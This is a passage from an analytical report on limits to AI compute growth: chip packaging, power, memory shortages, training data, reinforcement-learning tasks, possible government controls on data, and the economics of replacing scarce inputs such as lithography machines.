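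In 2024 and 2025, attention moved to power, partly because of Epoch AI's forecast and partly because individual sites were growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 500 systems and found that the power needs of the leading ones had doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, needed 300 megawatts. Five more doublings would take the leading system to almost 10 gigawatts by March 2030, about twice what Epoch AI had thought a single campus could get.

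The evidence that power was limiting AI in those years is mixed. Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in, but Nvidia was selling everything that TSMC could package, so other buyers evidently had somewhere to put their chips. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get delivered hardware running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that this was down to weeks by late 2025. That is hard to reconcile with a general and worsening power shortage, though these times are measured from delivery, and a company may delay delivery until its building is ready.

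It seems that packaging limited how many chips the industry could make, while power limited how quickly some companies could install them. Epoch AI's claim that power would run short first was about 2030, so neither Microsoft's troubles nor CoreWeave's progress shows whether it is right.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The memory shortage has been the most dramatic of the three, and it spread to ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. HBM is a specialised form of DRAM, and Epoch AI noted in 2024 that memory makers had increased HBM output largely by taking capacity away from ordinary DRAM. The forecast modelled HBM as an input to AI but had no separate limit for ordinary memory.

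Han (2026) reported in *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026* that by the summer of 2026, buyers of ordinary DRAM were waiting longer for deliveries and paying more. The contract price of one common chip, a 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was just under $200 billion, 369 per cent higher than a year before, according to Counterpoint Research figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. DRAM shipments rose by only about 4 per cent, so nearly all of the increase came from prices. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 per cent.

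HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in that quarter, although HBM revenue nearly doubled. Counterpoint attributes the drop to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using other software. It says these agents need many conventional servers as well as accelerators, and those servers use ordinary memory.

The memory shortage is forecast to continue. In late October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) quoted industry sources who expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent over the following two to three quarters. This is hearsay, and such a large fall in total output would be surprising at these prices, so the figure may describe what is left for smaller customers. Herbst reported that the head of Team Group expects the shortage to last until late 2028, with the worst of it running through mid-2027. Almost nobody in the industry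 forecasts a fall in prices. The chairman of Transcend, another memory company, expects them to level off, while the research firm TrendForce expects increases to speed up again in early 2027.

The memory shortage's effect on AI is harder to see than its effect on laptops. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Judging by the data so far, AI companies have mostly coped with the shortage by paying more than other buyers.

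Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the total stock of AI chips, including those sold in the surge of 2023, had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The later figure of 2.5-fold is compatible with that estimate because it covers only new additions. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the stock will gradually slow to match it.

Over two years, the scarcest part changed from packaging to memory, but the growth of new capacity stayed fairly steady. A forecaster who extended the trend in 2024 would have predicted total capacity more accurately than the bottleneck.

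Some analysts expect logic dies to run short next. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, forecasts that logic and memory will be the limits by 2030, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a third-party summary of his views. Data up to the end of 2025 showed little sign of this. The four designers' share of advanced logic rose from about 7 per cent in 2024 to 10 per cent in 2025. If the share kept growing by the same proportion each year, it would pass half around 2030, so Patel's date is plausible, but until then AI companies can buy much capacity away from phone makers.

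### Is American power short, or only slow to connect?

Patel also disagrees that power will run short first. The same summary quotes Patel as saying, "Scaling power in the US will not be a problem," with about 20 gigawatts a year coming from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and improvements to the grid.

That rate has a precedent in the United States, which by Epoch AI's figures added a net 250 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, or 25 a year. A training run that needs 6 gigawatts would take half a per cent of the country's total generating capacity. The researchers also estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips, even if developers had to pay for new power plants themselves.

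Time is the larger problem, and the waits vary a great deal. These are Epoch AI's figures from 2024:

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Building a gas or solar plant | under 2 years |
| Getting a large transformer | up to 2 years |
| Building a power station of over 3 gigawatts | about 5 years |
| Getting permission to connect a new plant to the grid | about 5 years |
| Completing a transmission line | about 10 years |

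A developer can therefore build a gas plant in two years and then be unable to connect it for another three. Some developers have tried to avoid the wait by buying power directly from a plant next door, but this can lead to disputes. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from an existing nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania. Two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300 megawatts, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs.

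The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The country can generate enough electricity for AI over five years, but a company that needs a connected site next year may not find one. Sites that already have a grid connection and permits are therefore valuable. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, arranged to use five such sites, with a combined 1.43 gigawatts, through the cloud company Fluidstack. The arrangement involved several developers, instead of waiting for one to prepare all five sites.

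So far, AI companies have found power faster than Epoch AI expected in 2024. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to OpenAI disclosures reproduced by Epoch AI. Internally, OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 was that the leading company would have about 10 gigawatts in 2030. OpenAI would reach that level about three years early if it meets its own forecast, but data-centre plans are sometimes delayed.

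Chip supply is also ahead of schedule. The 2024 forecast was that the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents for one developer to train a model with 2e29 FLOP. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, when the total was tripling each year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027. It is much less clear whether any developer is on course to use that many chips for a single run, because the leading developers no longer disclose enough about their training.

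### Will demand or money be the next limit?

Until recently, forecasts focused on training. Shortages now depend at least as much on running models for customers, where forecasters have to compare supply with demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tries to make that comparison in tokens.

The researchers estimated how fast the world's most recent Nvidia chips could run one large open model, Kimi K2.6. They calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data in and out of memory, then corrected the result against 111 real tests. The speed depends heavily on how much text the model has to take into account. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with short requests of about 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens, as in a long programming task.

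Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so there was plenty of capacity for short requests and possibly too little for long ones. The researchers estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple each year, and even if demand started at a tenth of capacity, it would catch up in a little over two years.

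The tenfold figure is the weak part of this argument because it comes from counts of all tokens at Google and across the industry, and nobody outside the companies knows how many came from small, cheap models. The researchers acknowledge this. The supply figure also needed correcting. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that lists the group's findings, reported that capacity for agents' long tasks had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Better use of the chips accounts for the difference.

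Computing power did show signs of running short in 2026, however. The hourly price of renting an accelerator rose about 30 per cent in the first months of the year. Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages because the company didn't have enough servers, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of a second site.

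With purchases on this scale, money could run out before chips or power. The Information considers capital the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and calculates that the data centres the world may want by 2030 could cost almost $7 trillion.

Epoch AI's study of financing reaches the opposite conclusion for the near term, and it has the better evidence. In November 2025, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion of debt. Of this, $34.5 billion is for Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Investors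 lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest protected part.

This shows that lenders will finance a fast-growing AI company at a tolerable price. But Anthropic may be the most favourable case, since its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. The guarantees also come from Broadcom and Google, whose profits depend on the same boom. If demand for AI fell sharply, the borrower and its guarantors would get into difficulty at the same time.

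Further ahead, money looks more likely to run short. The five largest American cloud companies were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry because they started with a small share of it, probably 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's example, the two companies start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. After that they can't grow faster than the total. For the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from around $1 trillion, which is possible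 only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

### What forecasters could see, and what they missed

Forecasts have been most accurate for inputs that take a long time to build. TSMC's plans to expand packaging were public years ahead. An analyst can know today that a grid connection that takes five years will limit what a company can do in 2028. Financing agreements are also informative. The lenders for Anthropic's TPUs expect to release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with about $24 billion paid out by summer 2027.

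Demand has been much harder to forecast. AI companies have to order capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and their own forecasts are not much better than anyone else's. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the range of possible outcomes more than a year ahead is "really, really wide" because small changes in weekly growth compound (24/7 Wall St., 2026). A company that grows by 4 per cent a week is 7.7 times larger after one year and 59 times larger after two. At 5 per cent a week, it is 12.6 times larger after one year and 160 times larger after two. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, between the two one-year figures, so a planner whose estimate of weekly growth was off by half a percentage point in either direction would have ended up with far too many chips or far too few.

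Forecasters also tended to assume that suppliers would expand as fast as they could, but memory makers have reason not to. A new factory takes years to build, and if demand has fallen by the time it opens, the owner faces huge fixed costs and low prices. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk of overcapacity even during the present shortage. Samsung made a record operating profit of roughly $80 billion in the third quarter of 2026 while the industry's shipments barely grew, so it lost little by waiting to expand. An estimate of what suppliers could build is therefore an upper limit on what they will build, and the gap may be widest in industries that have been through a glut.

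Forecasts that treat each input as fixed leave out the ways companies get around a shortage. Anthropic rented a rival's data centre and spread its power needs over five sites. Engineers got far more work out of the same chips. These responses are hard to model in advance because many of them happen only when a shortage makes them worthwhile.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. TSMC doubled its packaging capacity in 2025 because it and its customers expected a severe shortage, and packaging then stopped being the main bottleneck. A 2023 forecast that packaging would still be the main bottleneck in 2026 would have been wrong, partly because companies had acted to prevent the shortage.

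## Is training data a bottleneck, and could governments control it?

Of the four limits that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the one for training data had the widest range. Epoch thought that by 2030 developers might have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens to train on, enough for a run of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. Power and chips would probably allow a run of 2e29 FLOP. Data would run out before a run of that size if the supply were near the bottom of the range, but would not be a limit this decade if it were near the top.

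### When would the text run out?

*Will we run out of data?*, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published in 2022 and revised in 2024, is the best-known forecast. It estimates when the largest training sets will be as large as the stock of public text written by people.

For the stock, they started from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

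$$\frac{250\ \text{billion pages} \times 7{,}000\ \text{bytes}}{4\ \text{bytes per token}} \approx 440\ \text{trillion tokens}$$

Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the researchers' median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is junk, and they judged that only 10 to 40 per cent of it, after removing duplicates, was good enough to use. But developers can train on the good text several times, which the researchers treated as equivalent to having up to five times as much of it. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

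The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Starting from 10 trillion, the time until they reach 400 trillion is

$$t = \frac{\ln(400/10)}{\ln 2.4} \approx 4.2\ \text{years}$$

This simplified version gives 2028, which is also the median of the full model. The full range was 2026 to 2032.

The 2022 version forecast that high-quality text, such as books and news, would run out before 2026. By 2024, other researchers had found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could outperform models trained on hand-picked collections, so there was much more usable text than the 2022 version had counted.

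Training sets grow so quickly that even a large error in the estimated stock of text only slightly changes the date when it runs out. Ten times as much text would last 2.6 years longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private messages and closed social media, if developers could use all of them, would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Paying people to write more is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

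A common rule of thumb converts tokens into compute. For the best result from a given amount of compute, a developer should use about 20 tokens for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model), and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With $D$ tokens, the model should therefore have $D/20$ parameters:

$$\text{compute} = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^2$$

With 400 trillion tokens, this comes to about 5e28 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, twice the effective stock of text. Because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, Epoch AI's 50-fold range in tokens becomes a range of more than 3,000-fold in compute.

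Developers often depart from the rule and train a smaller model on more data, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if leading developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, the text would run out about a year sooner.

### What has happened since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, estimated that training sets were growing 2.7-fold a year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so at that rate the largest sets would reach about 110 trillion tokens in 2026, roughly a quarter of the effective stock. The leading companies don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't check this figure.

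Some prominent people think training data has already run out. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the world had reached "peak data", and Elon Musk said developers had exhausted all human data for training. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* cites both statements and disputes them. If Sutskever and Musk meant all public text, the estimates above contradict them, but they may be right about the good text that is easy to collect.

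The shortage can also be worse in some languages than in others. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If that share holds for tokens, the web's 510 trillion tokens include under 7 trillion in Chinese, less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3. But models can also learn from other languages, and Chinese developers have stayed competitive, so the shortage seems more likely to weaken Chinese-language products than to limit Chinese AI as a whole.

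### Repetition, video and synthetic data

Training on the same text again helps less each time. Villalobos and colleagues relied on experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, who estimated that repetition could help at most as much as having 3 to 15 times as much text. Reaching the upper figure would take far more passes than the one to four that developers typically make, so the forecast assumes a gain of at most five times. Since the 2028 date already includes this gain, repetition can't postpone it much further.

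Images and video could add more training data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the internet had about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second, they would add about 400 trillion tokens, close to the amount of text. But the 22 is a guess about future, more efficient software. One model of the time used 1,024 tokens per image, and at that rate the same images would count as about 47 times as many tokens without containing any more information. It is also unclear how much a model learns about writing or reasoning from video, so it would be a mistake to treat these tokens as equal to text.

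Models can generate synthetic training data in almost any quantity. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion words a day. But the quality of synthetic data is a problem. When researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models, the results became more uniform and less realistic, which is known as model collapse. Mixing in human-written text reduces this effect. Synthetic data has worked best in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and developers can discard the wrong ones.

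It also costs compute. Epoch AI considered a developer who wants to train a new model with ten times the compute of an existing one, using only text from the existing model. That text would normally be too poor. But if the old model reasons step by step, using about ten times as much computing per answer, its output becomes about as good as that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Running a model takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the new model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters ($N$) as the old one:

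$$\frac{\text{cost of generating the data}}{\text{cost of training on it}} \approx \frac{2 \times N \times 10 \times D}{6 \times 3.2N \times D} \approx 1$$

Generating the data would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. Epoch AI called this approach speculative, since nobody had shown it working for the main training of a leading model. If it works, a developer can replace missing text with compute, which eases the data shortage but worsens shortages of chips and power.

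### Are good tasks now the scarce input?

The most important change since the 2024 forecasts is the growth of reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. The developer gives the model a problem, such as a faulty program with a set of tests. The model tries many times, the tests show which attempts succeeded, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. People have to supply only the problems and a way to check the answers.

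Reasoning training needs very little human data. Epoch AI estimates in *AI in 2030* that the reasoning training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers. The model generated trillions of tokens of attempts from these, about 100,000 for each human-made token. Epoch AI concluded that human text might run out by 2030 but that data in general would not.

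More recent models rely on the same method. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes how Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, made its October 2026 model from an earlier one, Kimi K3, mainly by adding reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas. Moonshot's engineers also built a shared system for checking the quality of the training environments, the software settings in which a model attempts its tasks. These checks matter because a faulty test can reward wrong answers thousands of times.

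Companies are paying a great deal for good tasks and expert judgement. Yao (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("Competition between large models enters its second half"), reports that revenue at Snorkel AI, an American data company, had risen about 18-fold in a year. Snorkel used to sell tools for labelling data and now sells finished datasets. In a project with a New York cancer hospital, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records, then refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. Software applied the rules to all the other records, so the project needed only a few experts. The resulting model identified a type of cancer with 93 per cent accuracy.

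Robotics companies have to create data that was never on the internet. Yao describes Mecka AI, which pays people to wear sensors while they make coffee or repair machines. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a system that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots.

High spending on tasks and expert feedback shows that they are valuable, but not that they are the bottleneck. Moonshot says that adding compute to its reinforcement learning brought steady, predictable gains. If so, the company still had enough good tasks to use more compute, and compute was the tighter limit. This is a developer's account of its own product, and a company with fewer tasks might find the opposite. Epoch AI also considered compute the main limit for general-purpose models, but noted that particular applications could lack data.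 On this evidence, tasks are probably a bottleneck in fields like medicine and robotics, where checking an answer requires an expert or a physical test, but not yet for AI as a whole.

### Could a government withhold data?

Governments would find it hard to control AI development by restricting general text, because thousands of organisations already have copies of the public web and a government can't recall them. Copyright comes closest to an existing restriction, but publishers can license their work instead of withholding it, as *The Atlantic*, *Time*, Vox Media and others have done with OpenAI. Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total amount of text available, though it could remove some of the best, such as books and reputable journalism.

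Private messages are different because a few companies hold them. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that messaging apps hold about a quadrillion tokens and social media platforms a similar amount. A government could forbid those companies to train on this data or share it, and privacy law already makes both hard. But developers could still train on everything else, so the ban would protect privacy without slowing AI much.

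Withholding data makes more sense when the aim is to keep a model from learning one dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with hacking before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

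Moonshot then tested versions with and without the removal on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

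| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released version still scored 48 points higher than Kimi K3, compared with 57 without the removal, so most of the improvement in hacking evidently came from general programming skill. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the released model was the first open-weight model to match a leading closed model from June on three simulated networks.

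Moonshot's stated aim was modest. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The results are consistent with that aim, but they give little support to the idea that a government could prevent dangerous hacking skills by restricting data, since any developer can write new security tasks and have software check the answers. China's government has proposed acting at a later stage than training data. Reuters reports that its draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws.

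Controlling training data may be more feasible in biology. When the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, trained its genetic model Evo 2, it left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Since those genomes are in public databases, someone with the model's weights can train it further on them. Biosecurity researchers have therefore proposed focusing controls on new experimental results, such as measurements of which genetic changes help a virus spread or escape immunity. Most biological data would stay open, but only vetted researchers could use the most dangerous data, and only on secure computers.

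Such results are harder to replace than hacking tasks. *AI in 2030* argues that specialist data matter most when a model can't learn the same thing from other data and when collecting the specialist data takes special skills or equipment. Measurements of dangerous viruses plausibly meet both conditions, because a computer can't run the experiment and few laboratories are equipped to do it safely.

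Governments could therefore most plausibly control data that are small in volume, specialised, not yet public and hard to recreate. Small datasets have few holders, and restricting specialised ones does little harm to other work. Restricting a dataset achieves little once it is public or someone can easily recreate it.

| Data | Small and specialised | Not yet public | Hard to regenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
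| General web text | No | No | Yes |
| Private messages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking tasks | Yes | Partly | No |
| Published virus genomes | Yes | No | Partly |
| New measurements of dangerous viruses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even for the data in the last row, a government would have to act before publication, so the rules would apply to laboratories, research funders and journals more than to AI companies. The rules would also have to cover models trained on the restricted data, because a rival could get some of the same information by training on their outputs. The protection would last only until AI systems could predict the restricted measurements from public data.

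## How can one judge whether an input is replaceable?

A restriction on data achieves little if developers can recreate the data, and the same is true of a machine or a material. Market shares can't settle the matter. The American monopoly on wafer-marking lasers had the highest possible HHI, although other countries could readily have built the lasers themselves. An analyst has to work out what buyers would do if the supplier stopped selling. They have four options:

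- buy from another supplier, or help a new one get started
- switch to another technique that does the same job
- use less of the input for each unit of output
- live off stocks, or off equipment they already own

Buyers often combine several of these, as chipmakers did when the war in Ukraine cut off much of their neon.

### Four ways to do without a supplier

If another firm already sells the same product, the most useful evidence is its spare capacity, since a rival with a full order book can't take on new customers. The buyer also has to qualify the new product by running it in the factory and checking that the finished chips are as good as before. In chipmaking this can take years, and even a qualified supplier may get few orders. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* describes a Chinese firm, Nata Opto-electronic, that built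 a production line for an advanced photoresist and later doubled its planned output to 50 tonnes. A customer qualified the product in December 2020, but Nata's volume was still low in 2026. Repeat orders would therefore have been a better sign than factories or approvals of whether Chinese chipmakers had a domestic supplier.

Switching to another technique can be quick if some factories already use it, but a technique that exists only in a laboratory may be a decade or more from use. The substitute may also need more of something else that is scarce. For example, chipmakers without EUV machines can print fine patterns with DUV machines by splitting each pattern over several exposures. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison in which the Chinese chipmaker SMIC's seven-nanometre process needs about 19 masks for multiple patterning up to the second layer of wiring, compared with about 10 in a TSMC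 process that uses EUV. The extra exposures take up time on DUV machines, which China also has trouble buying. An analyst therefore needs to know a substitute technique's yield and inputs, as well as whether it works.

The third option, using less, depends on how much buyers waste now. If the best factory uses 30 litres of a gas per wafer and the average one uses 50, the average factory could cut its use by 40 per cent by copying the best. Recycling rates and responses to past price rises are also good evidence, because they show what buyers did when they had a reason to economise. Buyers can cut waste within months, but redesigning a product to need less of the input may take years. Developers can also reduce the number of chips they need by finding better algorithms.

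Stocks of an input help immediately but eventually run out. For materials and components, the time a stock will last is its size divided by the rate of use. The 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory that Samsung reportedly sent to China in December 2024 would be enough for 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

Machines are harder to assess because how long they last depends on repairs. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a commentator on chipmaking, estimates that China has about 350 advanced lithography machines running and points out that hardly anyone has discussed what would happen to them if ASML had to stop supplying parts and service. If a tenth of the remaining machines failed permanently each year, about 207 would be left after five years. The real rate is unknown and would depend on how many parts the factories have stored, how well their own engineers can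 repair the machines, and how many parts they can salvage from broken ones.

ASML's accounts give some idea of how much support its machines need. Service and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Peter Wennink, its former chief executive, has said that ASML can service most of its machines in China but can't use American spare parts that fall under export controls. So an owner can lose access to a part long after buying the machine.

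### From a prototype to a supply

News reports about replacements often concern prototypes. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of it was of Chinese origin. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported that the source was still three to five years from mass production. Another Chinese group, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, has reached around 100 watts, and the sources in ASML's production machines deliver roughly 600, according to Tom's Hardware. A lithography machine must deliver a certain amount of light to each part of the wafer, so with everything else equal, a 15-watt source would take 40 times as long as a 600-watt one.

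More power wouldn't be enough either. A factory runs its machines day and night, and Li names long-term stability as another major engineering problem for the Shanghai device. Despite the 90 per cent figure, a foreign government can still stop production if the remaining 10 per cent includes a part that only a firm in its country can make.

Much of what a new supplier lacks is tacit know-how, which engineers gain from practice and can't fully write down. Trumpf, a German company, makes the powerful lasers that drive ASML's EUV light sources. *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech* (Kuo, 2026) reports that the company attributes this technology to more than 40 years of research and development and more than 20 years of work with ASML. A newcomer could need less time, because it knows that EUV works and which design succeeded, and it can hire people with experience. For example,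 the leader of one Chinese light-source team worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021. Trumpf also has a commercial interest in describing its lead as hard to close. Still, 20 years of joint work with one customer suggests that even a rival with a complete set of drawings would have a lot left to learn.

Yield can decide whether a technically successful replacement is worth having. SemiAnalysis has estimated SMIC's seven-nanometre process at about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly double the rate of comparable TSMC processes. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a chip, the share of good chips is

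$$\text{yield} = e^{-A \times D}$$

where $A$ is the chip's area and $D$ is the number of defects per unit of area. For a chip of 8 square centimetres, about the size of the logic die in an H100, a rate of 0.07 gives a yield of 57 per cent and a rate of 0.14 gives 33 per cent. The second factory has to process 75 per cent more wafers to make the same number of good chips. Real chips can survive some defects because designers include spare circuits, so the calculation exaggerates the loss, but the penalty for large chips is real. AI accelerators are among the largest chips that anyone makes.

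### What does losing an input cost?

Economists summarise all these ways of adapting in one number, the elasticity of substitution. It is zero in the fixed-proportions model. The standard way to allow for some flexibility is to assume a constant elasticity, $s$, between all the inputs. The lowest cost of making one unit of output is then

$$C = \left(a_1 p_1^{1-s} + a_2 p_2^{1-s} + \ldots\right)^{\frac{1}{1-s}}$$

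where $p_1$ is the price of the first input and $a_1$ is a constant that reflects how useful it is. Each input's share of total cost equals its term in the brackets divided by the sum of all the terms.

Losing an input has the same effect as an infinite price. If $s$ is greater than 1, the exponent $1-s$ is negative, so the term for the lost input falls to zero. Suppose the lost inputs made up a share $w$ of the original cost. The sum in the brackets is now only $1-w$ times what it was, and the cost per unit rises by the factor

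$$\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}} = (1-w)^{\frac{1}{1-s}} = (1-w)^{-\frac{1}{s-1}}$$

The table gives this factor for several cases. A value of 1.41 means that the product costs 41 per cent more.

| Share of cost lost ($w$) | $s = 6$ | $s = 3$ | $s = 1.5$ | $s = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.41 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 90% | 1.58 | 3.16 | 100 | 10 billion |

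If buyers can switch easily, they can lose half of their inputs and pay only 15 per cent more. If $s$ is 1.1, losing inputs that account for 5 per cent of the cost raises that cost by two-thirds. The largest increases mean that nobody would make the product. When $s$ is 1 or less, losing even a tiny share of inputs makes the cost infinite, so production stops.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use this formula to measure how much power a dominant state has over other countries. They write it as

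$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\omega}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

which is the same expression with different letters. But they apply it to something narrower than the full cost of a product. Their $\omega$ is the dominant state's share of what a country spends on foreign supplies of an input, and the result is the rise in the price of those foreign supplies as a group. The country can also turn to its own producers, which reduces the damage.

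For goods, they use an elasticity of 6 between different foreign suppliers and 3 between foreign and domestic ones. If a country buys 30 per cent of its goods abroad, and half of those come from a state that cuts it off, it has to spend 15 per cent more on foreign goods to get the same benefit, even if the remaining suppliers don't raise their prices. The cost of all its goods, foreign and domestic, rises by just 3.8 per cent. For financial services, they use an elasticity of only 1.78 between foreign suppliers. A country that loses half of its foreign supply then has to spend 2.4 times as much on foreign financial services to get the same benefit, because the remaining suppliers are poor substitutes for the lost ones. This is one reason they find that finance is an important source of American power over other countries, while almost all of China's comes from manufacturing.

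The formula also shows why a small alternative supplier can be valuable. At an elasticity of 1.78, losing a state that controls 95 per cent of foreign supply multiplies the price of the group by 47. If the state controls 85 per cent, the factor is 11. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a little in the few places where one state controls nearly all the supply.

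This conclusion depends on the alternative supplier's ability to expand, and a firm with 10 per cent of the market may take years to supply the other 90 per cent. The model assumes that the country is too small to affect world prices, so it can buy as much as it likes from the remaining suppliers. That may be a good description of a small country that needs another source of machine parts, but it fits poorly when the Chinese chip industry is looking for lithography machines, or when an American cloud company needs chip packaging and every line is busy.

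The elasticity is also "a notoriously difficult parameter to estimate", as the researchers put it. Their figure of 6 is for goods in general, and the elasticity for EUV machines must be far lower. It also changes with time, because a buyer who has no alternative this month may have several in five years. Their calculation assumes that firms can choose all their inputs afresh, so it applies to the medium run. In the first weeks after a cut-off, output depends more on existing stocks, and the fixed-proportions model is a better guide.

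### Cheap inputs and ruinous losses

Akimitsu's argument about gallium, that the danger is losing it rather than paying more for it, rests on a standard result about costs. If an input's share of the cost is $\theta$, a small percentage rise in its price raises the cost of the product by about $\theta$ times as much:

$$\%\ \text{change in cost} \approx \theta \times \%\ \text{change in price}$$

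As $\theta$ approaches zero, so does the effect of a higher price.

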